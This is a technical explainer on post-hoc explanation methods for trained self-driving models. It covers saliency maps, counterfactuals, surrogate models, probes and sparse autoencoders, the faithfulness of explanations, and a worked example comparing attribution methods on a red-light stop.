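# Post-hoc explanation methods for trained self-driving models

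## Driving models and what it means to explain one after training

A driving model is a neural network trained to turn sensor data into steering, speed or a planned path. Post-hoc explanation methods examine the model after training to find out why it made a particular decision or how it behaves in general. Older self-driving systems have separate modules for perceiving the road, predicting what others will do, planning a path and controlling the car, and an engineer can read what passes from one module to the next. An end-to-end model is a single network that engineers train as a whole, from sensor input to driving output. It needs post-hoc explanation because its behaviour, such as when it brakes, is determined by its parameters rather than by rules written in code. The number of parameters ranges from a quarter of a million in an early model to several billion in recent ones, and a reader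 cannot interpret any of them on its own.

The term "end-to-end" has broadened over the years. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many current models have recognisable internal structure, such as a map of the scene from above. They count as end-to-end because training adjusts that structure to improve the final driving output.

Suppose a car controlled by a driving model stops at a junction behind another car waiting at a red light. The stop is correct, but it doesn't by itself show whether the red light, the waiting car, or something else in the image caused it.

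### Three kinds of driving model

The simplest driving models map a camera image straight to a steering command. Dean Pomerleau built one in 1989, and the standard modern example is NVIDIA's PilotNet. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained it on images from about 72 hours of human driving. The trained network takes one image from a front-facing camera and outputs the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero for straight ahead, negative for left and positive for right. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. PilotNet does not control speed, so in the red-light scene it could stay in its lane but could not brake. A later version, described in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), outputs a desired trajectory instead. Codevilla,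 López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, used a network that takes a camera image, the car's current speed and a command such as "take the next right", and outputs the vehicle's controls, including the brake.

A scoring planner works by selection. It holds a set of candidate trajectories, each a list of future positions at fixed time intervals, gives every candidate a score and picks the best. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, write this as

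τ* = arg max s(τ, o), over all τ in T,

where o is the current sensor input, T the set of candidates, s the learned score and τ* the trajectory that the car will follow. Some planners generate fresh candidates for each scene. Others use a fixed set, which their designers obtain by clustering recorded human trajectories. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) shows 8,192 candidates with separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress and lane keeping. SparseDriveV2 combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles, which gives about 262,000 candidates, and discards most of them in a coarse first pass.

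An investigator can learn more from separate scores than from one steering number. At the red light, the investigator can check whether the candidates that drive on lost points for a likely collision or for running the light. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) study frozen planners, meaning trained models whose parameters they hold fixed. They link patterns in a planner's internal activations to its individual scores, including those for collision avoidance, traffic-light compliance and progress.

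A vision-language-action model, such as NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), takes images and text and produces text and driving actions. Alpamayo-R1's inputs are images from several cameras, a record of the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. It first generates a short passage of reasoning, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, and then a trajectory for roughly the next six seconds. For the red-light scene, the passage might read "stop behind the lead vehicle because the light is red".

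That sentence may not explain the trajectory. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into values for acceleration and curvature. As it does so, it uses internal values that the language model computed for the images, the motion record and the written reasoning. Information about the waiting car can therefore reach the trajectory without passing through the sentence, so a correct sentence next to a correct stop does not prove that the sentence produced the stop.

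### What the models learn from, and what a test score measures

Most driving models learn by imitation: training adjusts them until their outputs match those of an expert driver, usually a human. The commonest form is behaviour cloning, which treats driving as a prediction problem over recorded examples. In the notation of Codevilla and colleagues, training looks for the parameters

θ* = arg min Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ).

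Here oᵢ is what the sensors recorded at moment i, cᵢ the navigation command, aᵢ what the expert did, π the model, and ℓ a measure of how far the model's action is from the expert's. The formula doesn't include the expert's reasons, so the model can reduce the error by using any pattern in the recordings that predicts the expert's action, whether or not the expert acted on it.

A model can learn a spurious correlation, which is a pattern in the training data that predicts the right action without being a reason for it. In recorded traffic, a red light and a stationary car ahead usually occur together. A model that ignores the light and stops only for the car will match the human driver in nearly all such recordings, but it will fail when its own car is first in the queue. Stopping for a stationary car is correct in itself. The spurious part is using that car as a stand-in for the light, so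 that the model treats an empty lane as permission to go. Codevilla and colleagues describe a related failure, the "inertia problem". A car waiting at a red light stays still in almost every recorded frame, so a model can come to associate low speed with not accelerating and then have trouble setting off again.

Imitation is no longer the only way to train a driving model. The system in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) uses no human demonstrations and learns to score trajectories by reinforcement learning, from rewards for good outcomes. This removes the human driver's habits from the training signal, but the system is still rewarded for any stop that avoids a collision, whatever feature of the scene triggered the stop.

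Test scores have the same limitation, and its severity depends on the test. In open-loop testing, the model receives recorded driving, and an evaluator compares its outputs with what the human driver did or with a set of rules. In closed-loop testing, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, so its actions affect what happens next. Suppose the model brakes slightly too late at the red light. An open-loop test puts the car back in the human driver's position at every frame, so each error stays small. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up and the car may hit the one in front. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake.

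Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, quantified the gap using published results. For seven models, they compared the average distance between planned and recorded paths with the closed-loop score in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The rank correlation was −0.36, where a perfect predictor would give −1, and it was not statistically significant. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. It multiplies terms for collisions and for staying on the drivable area by a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress, so a serious violation can bring the whole score to zero. But eight models is a small sample, and some rankings still differed. The planner SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving, where its caution led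 to penalties for driving too slowly. The original NAVSIM score, unlike the extended version, also has no term for traffic lights, so a planner could run a red light across an empty junction without losing points.

Good test results don't show that a model drives for the right reasons. Wang and colleagues recall an earlier result in which a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results of its time on nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded city driving. The network received no images, so it had no information about traffic lights or the car in front. Closed-loop testing would soon expose a model like that, but it might not expose one that stops only for the car in front and ignores the light. If the test routes, like the training data, put a car in front at most red lights, that model could still get full marks.

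### Kinds of explanation

The usual way of sorting explanation methods for driving comes from a survey by Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (2021; final version 2022). It separates post-hoc explanations, which come from examining a model after training, from built-in ones, such as an extra output that labels the traffic light as red, which designers plan into the network beforehand. According to the survey, post-hoc methods explain a model "without conceding any predictive performance", which is true as long as the method doesn't change the model's computation.

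Post-hoc methods also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision on one input, such as stopping at a particular light, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across many inputs. The survey classes saliency maps and counterfactual explanations as local. Saliency maps are images that mark the regions that most influenced the output, according to a given method. Counterfactual explanations are small, realistic changes to the input that change the decision. The survey classes model translation and the study of representations as global. Model translation means training a simpler, readable surrogate model to imitate the driving model, and representations are the values a network computes internally between input and output.

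Suppose that the model at the junction really did stop for the lead car alone. If each method worked as intended, the results might look like this:

| Method | Scope | Result for the red-light stop | Driving studies in the 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Local | The lead car is bright, the traffic light dark | Several, including work on PilotNet |
| Counterfactual explanation | Local | With the lead car gone from the image, the model drives on through the red light | A few |
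| Model translation | Global | A rule such as "stop if a stationary car is close ahead", with no condition about lights | None |
| Representations | Global | Internal values that follow the distance to the car ahead, and none with an effect on braking that follow the light's colour | One, on software testing |

The global half of the scheme was nearly empty in 2021. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) keeps the same tree, and its global half still has "Not available" beside model translation. The paper adds explanations for models trained by reinforcement learning, explanations written by language models, and a timing scale that runs from milliseconds during an emergency to years after a trip.

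Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) changed more in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*. They objected that the earlier survey covered only camera-based, end-to-end systems, and they included modular ones. They replaced the single tree with several independent properties, including a method's stage (post-hoc or built-in), the form and scope of its explanation, and the medium used to present it to a person. They also grouped the literature by purpose, such as monitoring a model while it drives. Between local and global scope they added "cohort", for an explanation that covers a group of inputs. This is often the most useful scope for an auditor. For example, "all stops at red lights with no car ahead" is a cohort, and the lead-car shortcut would show there.

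A vision-language-action model does not fit neatly into any of these schemes. Its written reasoning is a built-in explanation, because the model learned to write it during training. Testing whether that reasoning affects the trajectory is post-hoc, because it requires examining the trained model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The results in the table depend on every method describing the model accurately, which no method guarantees. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. If a model stopped because of the lead car, a saliency map with a bright patch on the red light would be highly plausible but wrong. A map that left the light dark would be faithful, but many viewers would suspect a fault in the method. Zablocki and colleagues warn against relying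 on human ratings to compare methods, since raters may favour the persuasive ones.

A better check is an intervention, which deliberately changes an input or internal value to measure the effect on the output. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) ran an early one on PilotNet in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*. Shifting only the image regions that their saliency method had marked changed the steering output nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

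### Who asks for explanations

How much faithfulness matters depends on who needs the explanation. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, distinguish road users, developers, regulators and insurers, and company executives, and note that a developer needs far more detail than a passenger does. An engineer wants to find and remove the cause of a fault, so an explanation that makes the model look better than it is would be worse than none. A certifier cares less about any single stop than about whether the model behaves safely in all the conditions its maker intends it for, and so needs global or cohort explanations.

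Crash investigators start from one past event, which may have had no witnesses. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road and nobody sees it happen. They suggest that an accurate log of the car's actions and the explanations for them could help establish the cause, though this depends on the explanations being correct.

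Passengers need short explanations. The user studies that Zablocki and colleagues review found that explanations build more trust when they come before the car acts, and that too much information can make people anxious. The dashboard message "Stopping for red light" would satisfy most passengers even if the model had responded only to the car in front, but in an investigator's log the same message would be false evidence.

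## Choosing a method: access to the model and effect on driving

Before running an explanation method on the model that stopped at the red light, an engineer has to decide which question to answer and find out how much of the model can be inspected. To find out which part of the image mattered, the engineer needs a saliency map. To find out whether the car would have driven on without the vehicle in front, the engineer needs a changed image. To find out whether the model generally uses the vehicle in front as a stand-in for the light, the engineer needs a global method or local explanations of many separate stops.

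Access to the model then narrows the choice of method. A developer has the parameters, the activations (the network's internal values) and usually the training data. An outside auditor may only be able to send in images and see the planned path. A crash investigator who has the car's log but not the model has the fewest options, because almost all post-hoc methods involve running the model again.

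### What each method needs

The table lists typical requirements. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input or internal value changes slightly. Computing it exactly requires access to the network's internals.

| Method family | Access to the model | Other material | Cost per explanation | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation methods (occlusion, LIME, SHAP) | Inputs and outputs only | None | Often hundreds or thousands of model runs | Local |
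| Integrated gradients and similar methods | Gradients | None | From one gradient calculation to a few hundred | Local |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and suitable feature maps | None | About one gradient calculation | Local |
| VisualBackProp | Activations of convolutional layers | None | Low enough to run in the car | Local |
| Counterfactual images | Inputs and outputs, often gradients too | An image generator | A search through many generated images | Local |
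| Surrogate model | Inputs and outputs only | Many driving scenes, ideally the training data | One training run, then almost nothing | Global |
| Linear probe | Activations | Driving scenes with labels | One short training run for each quantity | Global |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, and the ability to change them for edits | Many driving scenes, ideally the training data | One training run for each model and layer, then little | Global, with local uses |

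The computing time that perturbation methods need can be a serious obstacle. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed three such methods on three planners that take images from six cameras. Each method hides parts of the images, runs the planner again and measures how far the planned trajectory moves. The fastest combination of method and planner took 174 seconds to explain a single moment of driving, and the slowest took 6,361 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters). These times are practical for one disputed stop, but explaining a thousand red-light stops would keep one machine busy for about two days even with the fastest combination.

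Counterfactual explanations of driving models can require both data and access to the model. Removing a car from a camera image takes an image generator trained on street scenes, and many generators also use the driving model's gradients to find a change that alters the decision. Zablocki and colleagues count it as an advantage that counterfactual explanations require neither the dataset nor the model, which matters to carmakers who guard both. That is nearly true for a loan application, where one can change the applicant's income and resubmit the form.

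### Do the methods work on any architecture?

According to Zablocki and colleagues, post-hoc tools "make little to no assumption about the model". This is a fair description of perturbation methods, since their users don't need to know what is inside the network. Occlusion covers part of the image and reruns the model. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of one input, and SHAP generalises LIME. Yang and colleagues ran their perturbation method on BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, which have very different architectures, using the published parameters unchanged.

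Some preparation still depends on the model. A perturbation method can track an image classifier's score for each class, but a planner outputs a trajectory, so Yang and colleagues had to choose a measure of change. They used the distance between the new trajectory and the original one. If the model starts from random noise, as Alpamayo-R1's action expert does, the investigator also has to reuse the same noise in every run, or some of the measured change will come from the noise. Running time also varies by model. The RISE method took 203 seconds per explanation on GenAD and 1,539 on UniAD.

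Gradient methods need every step from the image to the output to be differentiable. In a scoring planner, the last step, picking the candidate with the highest score, is not. Investigators usually explain the winning candidate's score instead, as Motzkus and Bernhard do. This shows what raised or lowered that score, but not why the runner-up scored less. There is little experience with gradient methods on vision-language-action models. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to planned trajectories across seven camera views, and describes the resulting attribution maps as less explored in the evaluation of these models.

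Grad-CAM also requires feature maps, which are grids of activations that keep the layout of the image, because it combines them with gradients. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, produce these grids at every stage. A planner that converts its camera images into a list of objects has no such grid after the conversion. The engineer can apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, but the choice of layer affects the resulting heatmap.

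VisualBackProp suits even fewer models because it was designed for convolutional networks such as PilotNet. It combines coarse activations from late layers with finer ones from early layers. Transformers, which most recent planners use, don't usually have this progression from fine to coarse grids, so the method would need to be redesigned for them.

The same procedure for training a sparse autoencoder can be used on different driving models, but each model needs its own autoencoder. Motzkus and Bernhard trained separate autoencoders for two planners, after finding a layer in each that summarised the scene and fed directly into the scoring. An engineer who retrains the driving model also has to train a new autoencoder and work out again what its features mean. Linear probes must be retrained and reinterpreted too. Surrogate models need only the driving model's inputs and outputs, but Zablocki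 and colleagues point out that most techniques for building them assume a classifier, and driving models usually produce steering values or trajectories.

### Does driving performance stay the same?

The survey's claim that post-hoc methods do not reduce performance is true exactly when the engineer only reads from the frozen model. Reading includes running the model on altered images, calculating gradients and copying activations. Engineers can do most audits this way, using recorded inputs and a computer outside the car.

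A post-hoc explanation method can affect driving when it adds a component to the path from input to output. A sparse autoencoder, for example, represents activations as a few active features, then rebuilds the activations from those features with some error. If the rest of the network receives the rebuilt activations, it receives the error too. When Motzkus and Bernhard inserted their chosen autoencoder into the planner GTRS, its score on the extended NAVSIM benchmark fell by roughly 5 per cent, from 0.524 to about 0.497.

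An engineer can avoid that loss by running the autoencoder on a copy of the activations and leaving the planner's own values in place. This is enough to find out which features are active at a red light. To find out what a feature does, the engineer has to change it, and any later measurements are of an edited model. A claim that such an edit improves driving should be based on a comparison with the original planner, because a comparison with the planner plus autoencoder would make recovered performance look like a gain.

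Explanations that run on board can also slow the planner down. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, using a planner that refines random noise into a trajectory. Their explanations show how strongly each of six rules, such as keeping clear of other vehicles or obeying the speed limit, would push the planned trajectory to change. Planning alone took 251 milliseconds per step on a desktop graphics card, and adding explanations computed with exact gradients raised this to 465 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about three metres in the extra time.

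Ye and colleagues then froze the planner and trained a small additional network to estimate the same values from what the planner had already computed. A step with this network took 246 milliseconds, with no measurable delay, and the network does not alter the trajectory. However, its explanations are less accurate. In simulated drives, it identified the same dominant rule as the exact calculation only about 71 per cent of the time.

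Neither version fully explains the planner. The formula for the exact values uses the rules, the scene and the finished trajectory but not the planner's parameters, so two planners that arrived at the same trajectory for different reasons would get the same values. The values are useful in a log for showing which rules were in tension with the plan, but they don't show why the planner chose it.

VisualBackProp uses the network's own activations, and Zablocki and colleagues report that it runs in real time and can be installed in a car. Perturbation methods are far too slow for that. Yang and colleagues say that their perturbation method, the fastest in their comparison, cannot yet support real-time monitoring.

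### Post-hoc or built-in explanation

An auditor of an existing model needs post-hoc methods unless the model's designers built in explanations. A team designing a new model can choose whether to build explanations in or add them after training. Adding them afterwards lets the team train the model only to drive, without constraints that might make it drive worse. Post-hoc methods also work on models such as PilotNet, which outputs steering without an explanation.

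In *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) notes that models that drive and explain themselves in language may drive less accurately and give unfaithful explanations. In the talk's closing table, Zablocki rates counterfactual explanations as faithful, and saliency maps and built-in explanations as unfaithful. These yes-or-no ratings are not based on a common measurement, and Zablocki helped develop the counterfactual methods rated faithful.

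The best-known argument against explaining black-box models is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched such a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, while any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its users can't tell which. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent.

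An explanation could match a model on every output and still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, only factors that correlate with it, such as age and criminal history. A surrogate for a driving model could mislead in the same way. For example, the rule "stop at red lights" would reproduce nearly all the recorded stops of a model that responds only to the car in front.

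Rudin also objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one example, a picture's map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as its map of the evidence for a flute. For the red-light stop, a bright patch on the lead car would not show whether the model treated the car as an obstacle or as a sign that the light was red.

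Rudin's evidence that simple models can match complex ones comes mainly from tables of meaningful facts. For example, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This evidence applies less directly to driving models that use camera images, which aren't divided into such facts. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but maintains that designers can build some forms of it into models without losing accuracy.

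The argument that explanations must be wrong also depends on Rudin's definition of an explanation as a separate model that imitates the first. That definition covers surrogates and LIME, but not experiments on the model itself. If an engineer edits the lead car out of the image and the frozen model then drives through the red light, the engineer has learned something true, though incomplete, about the model. The engineer could still misinterpret the result, because the edit may have changed more than intended.

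### Does ordinary training leave anything to explain?

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) raise an objection that also applies to interventions. Ordinary training rewards a model for correct predictions, but does not require its internal values to correspond to meaningful units or the model to respond sensibly when part of the input is missing. Post-hoc methods therefore look for structure that may not exist.

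Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first is agreement, meaning that the explanation has to predict what an intervention will do:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.

Here Δ is the change in the output that the experimenter observes, Δ̂ is the change the explanation implies, and ξ is the error the experimenter will accept. A linear probe can fail this condition because the model may not use a quantity that can be read from its activations. A gradient can fail because it measures the effect of a tiny change, while the engineer wants to know the effect of removing the whole car.

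The second condition is validity, meaning that the model's training must have prepared it for the kind of intervention used. Occlusion often fails this condition. If a driving model has never been trained on images with a grey rectangle in the road, it may brake because of the rectangle, and the engineer would then draw the wrong conclusion about whatever the rectangle covered.

Post-hoc methods aren't guaranteed to succeed, but according to the paper each "can in principle succeed". An engineer can test agreement on a frozen model by using the explanation to predict the effect of a change, making the change and comparing the result with the prediction. Validity is harder to establish, but a realistic image of an empty lane is closer to the training data than a grey rectangle is. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to test each explanation before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the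 explanation is false.

Madsen and colleagues propose training models for explanation from the start instead. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns from text with words masked out, so a missing word is a familiar input, and it passes its predictions through a layer that includes labelled concepts. It came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing. However, Guide Labs, which built it, has an interest in the result, and a language model provides only indirect evidence about driving. The guarantee also covers only specified kinds of explanation and doesn't make the whole network understandable.

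An explanation built into a driving model isn't necessarily faithful either. Some models calculate attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes at a given step, and designers often display these weights as an explanation. Zablocki and colleagues cite work on language in which randomly shuffling the weights usually left the output unchanged.

Written explanations have a similar weakness, because the reason a model gives may not match its action. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, argue that a model should produce both in the same pass to remove potential mismatches. But in their model, XYZ-Drive, the two start from separate internal outputs, so a mismatch is still possible, as it is with Alpamayo-R1.

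### Do interpretable designs drive worse?

The few experiments that measure the effect on driving don't show a consistent loss in performance. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) added a training term that encourages the internal feature maps of TCP, a model with a single front camera, to respond to different parts of the image. The average driving score over five runs rose from 53.1 to 61.9 on one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, and the score on CARLA's public leaderboard rose from 58.6 to 70.7.

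The 12-point leaderboard gain calls for some caution, because implementation details can evidently shift the score by more than that. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn note that the original TCP paper reported a score of 69, while another group's reproduction reached 48 and their own about 58. The comparison is fairer than these differences suggest, though, because the same team trained both versions.

It is less clear how much more interpretable the model became. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn made heat maps with EigenCAM, itself a post-hoc method, and measured how much of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights the maps covered. In one simulated town, average coverage rose from 9 to 30 per cent. The maps moved towards objects a person would consider relevant, which is mainly evidence of plausibility. To test faithfulness, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn would have had to remove those objects and see whether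 the driving changed.

Ye and colleagues got mixed results when they built their six rules into the planner's training. In closed-loop simulation on the nuPlan planning benchmark, the overall score rose from 82.8 to 84.5 on one set of scenarios and from 68.9 to 70.6 on a harder one, but fell from 82.7 to 81.4 on a third. The collision score improved and progress along the route declined on all three sets, so the overall result depends partly on how much weight the benchmark gives to caution.

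XYZ-Drive reached its goal without a major infraction in 95 per cent of test episodes, compared with a reported 80 per cent for the previous best system. Patapati and colleagues tested sixteen variants of the model, but none of them left out the written explanation, so the experiment can't show how producing it affected the driving.

These results are evidence against the assumption that making a model more interpretable always makes it drive worse. They don't test the strong form of Rudin's proposal, because all three systems are still large networks whose calculations nobody can follow from input to output.

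## Finding which parts of the image influenced a decision

A saliency map of the red-light stop should show whether the model responded to the lead car, the light or something else. To make one, an engineer picks a number from the model's output and measures how much each part of the image contributes to it. The map depends on which number the engineer picks and how they measure the contributions, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both.

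### Choosing the number to explain

PilotNet originally produced a single number, the inverse turning radius, so engineers didn't have to choose which output to explain. The version in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* outputs a trajectory, and the XPeng model in *TuringPAI* plans 72 positions over six seconds. An engineer has to reduce such a plan to one number. For a question about steering, the car's sideways position after two seconds would be suitable, and is likely to highlight lane markings. For a question about braking, the distance the car covers in six seconds would be suitable, and is likely to highlight the lead car or the traffic light.

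The distance between the original plan and the new one is a good measure of influence when the engineer hides part of the image, but it is useless for gradient methods. At the original image, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient of the squared distance is zero for every pixel.

With a scoring planner, the engineer can explain one candidate's score or the difference between two. Suppose the lane markings add 2 points both to a candidate that stops and to one that drives on, since both stay in the lane. The lead car adds 1 point to stopping and takes 3 from driving on. In a map of the stopping candidate's score, the lane markings are the brightest feature. In a map of the difference,

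s(τ_stop, o) − s(τ_go, o),

the lane markings count for 0 and the lead car for 4. The second map is the one that bears on why the car stopped instead of driving on.

*Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows the same effect in a real network, which outputs driving controls and also predicts the state of the traffic light. Maps of the control outputs highlighted the centre of the road or the vehicle ahead, while maps of the traffic-light prediction highlighted the traffic light, though not the red lamp itself. The traffic-light maps don't show that the light affects the brakes, because the model could predict the light's state correctly and still not use it for driving.

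### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest map is the gradient. If x is the image and f(x) the chosen number, the value for pixel i is

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which f changes as the pixel's value changes. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels. The result is often speckled, so engineers may average the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added, a technique called SmoothGrad.

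Because a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, it can miss the lead car when the model already responds to that car as strongly as it can. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe integrated gradients as a remedy for this saturation. The formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα,

where x̄ is a baseline image that stands for the absence of any content, often plain black.

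The engineer makes a series of blends between the baseline and the real image, perhaps fifty, and computes the gradient at each. For each pixel, the engineer then averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the real pixel and the baseline pixel. The values for all pixels should add up to f(x) − f(x̄). If they don't, the series needs more steps. A black baseline always gives black pixels a value of zero, so a black lead car could almost disappear from the map even if it caused the stop.

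Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of on pixels. The engineer first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight, the average gradient of f over all Z positions in the map, then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ).

The last step enlarges L to the size of the image. Discarding negative values makes sense for a classifier, where the user wants evidence for a class, but it can mislead for steering. PilotNet's output is positive for right and negative for left, so a standard Grad-CAM map shows only what pushes the car to the right. To find what pushes it to the left, the engineer has to run the method again on −f.

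Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. If the final layer has a 10 by 20 grid for an image of 80 by 160 pixels, each grid position corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and a distant traffic light may fill only part of one block.

### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion covers a region R, runs the model again and records the change:

Δ_R = f(x) − f(x with R covered).

The engineer can slide a grey square across the image, or cover whole objects such as the lead car one at a time, and check how the model's decision changes. Covering one thing at a time fails when the image contains redundant information. If the model can steer using either lane line alone, covering one of them has little effect, so both look unimportant.

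RISE hides many regions at once, at random. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a benchmark of models that monitor whether a driver's eyes are open, gives its formula as

S(x) = 1/(K·E[M]) × Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) Mₖ.

Each of the K masks Mₖ keeps some pixels and blacks out the others. ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average share of pixels a mask keeps. A pixel's score is therefore roughly the average output over the masks that leave it visible.

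LIME divides the image into n patches and makes many copies with different patches hidden. For each copy, zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME then fits a linear model by minimising

Σ_z w(z) [f(z) − (β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢzᵢ)]²,

where the weight w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original image. The coefficient βᵢ is the importance of patch i.

SHAP calculates how much a patch changes the output when it joins a set S of patches that are already visible, and averages over the possible sets:

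φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the patches could appear. Fifty patches have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so practical versions use a sample of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's steering output depends on a lane edge, a, and a shadow, b:

f = 0.8a + 0.3ab.

The lane edge and the shadow are both present, so a = 1, b = 1 and f = 1.1. In the baseline, a and b are both zero. The shadow has no effect alone, but it strengthens the response to the lane edge, perhaps by increasing the contrast.

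For integrated gradients, a and b both equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for the lane edge is 0.8 + 0.3α, which averages 0.95, and the gradient for the shadow is 0.3α, which averages 0.15. Occlusion instead gives the lane edge 1.1, because removing it lowers the output from 1.1 to 0, and the shadow 0.3, because removing it lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.8.

| Method | Lane edge | Shadow | Sum |
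|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the original image | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Removing one input at a time | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| SHAP, zero baseline | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.1 |

The methods treat the term 0.3ab differently. Removing either input removes the whole term, so occlusion assigns the full term to each input, and the values it assigns add up to more than the output. Integrated gradients split the term equally between the two inputs.

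Both answers are correct. An engineer who wants to know what the car would do if the shadow vanished needs the 0.3, because the output would fall by that much. One who wants to divide the output of 1.1 among its causes needs 0.95 and 0.15. The engineer can't tell from either pair of numbers that the shadow does nothing without the lane edge, and has to run the model with the shadow alone to find that out.

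The choice of baseline and sample weights also changes the result. If the baseline keeps the shadow and removes only the lane edge, integrated gradients assign 1.1 to the lane edge and 0 to the shadow. If LIME gives half weight to the copies with one input missing and a quarter to the copy with both missing, its coefficients become 1.0 for the lane edge and 0.2 for the shadow.

### VisualBackProp, layer by layer

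Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, combine late layers with early ones because the late layers have discarded most irrelevant detail, while the early ones are sharp but full of clutter. For PilotNet, with its five convolutional layers, the steps are:

1. Run the image through the network and, in each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one.
2. Enlarge the averaged map of the fifth layer to the size of the fourth. The enlargement uses the fifth layer's filter size and stride, with every weight set to 1 and every bias to 0.
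3. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, by the averaged map of the fourth layer.
4. Enlarge the product to the size of the third layer, multiply again, and continue down to the first layer.
5. Enlarge the last product to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

A region stays bright only if every layer was active there. The calculation took 2.0 milliseconds on a laptop graphics card, compared with 24.6 milliseconds for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each neuron.

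Bojarski and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant, a pixel's value in the map is its brightness in the image times a sum over all paths from that pixel to the last convolutional layer. Each path contributes the product of the activations along it. Their definition of a pixel's real contribution also includes the weight of every connection on the path, but they argue that leaving the weights out makes little difference when the filters are small.

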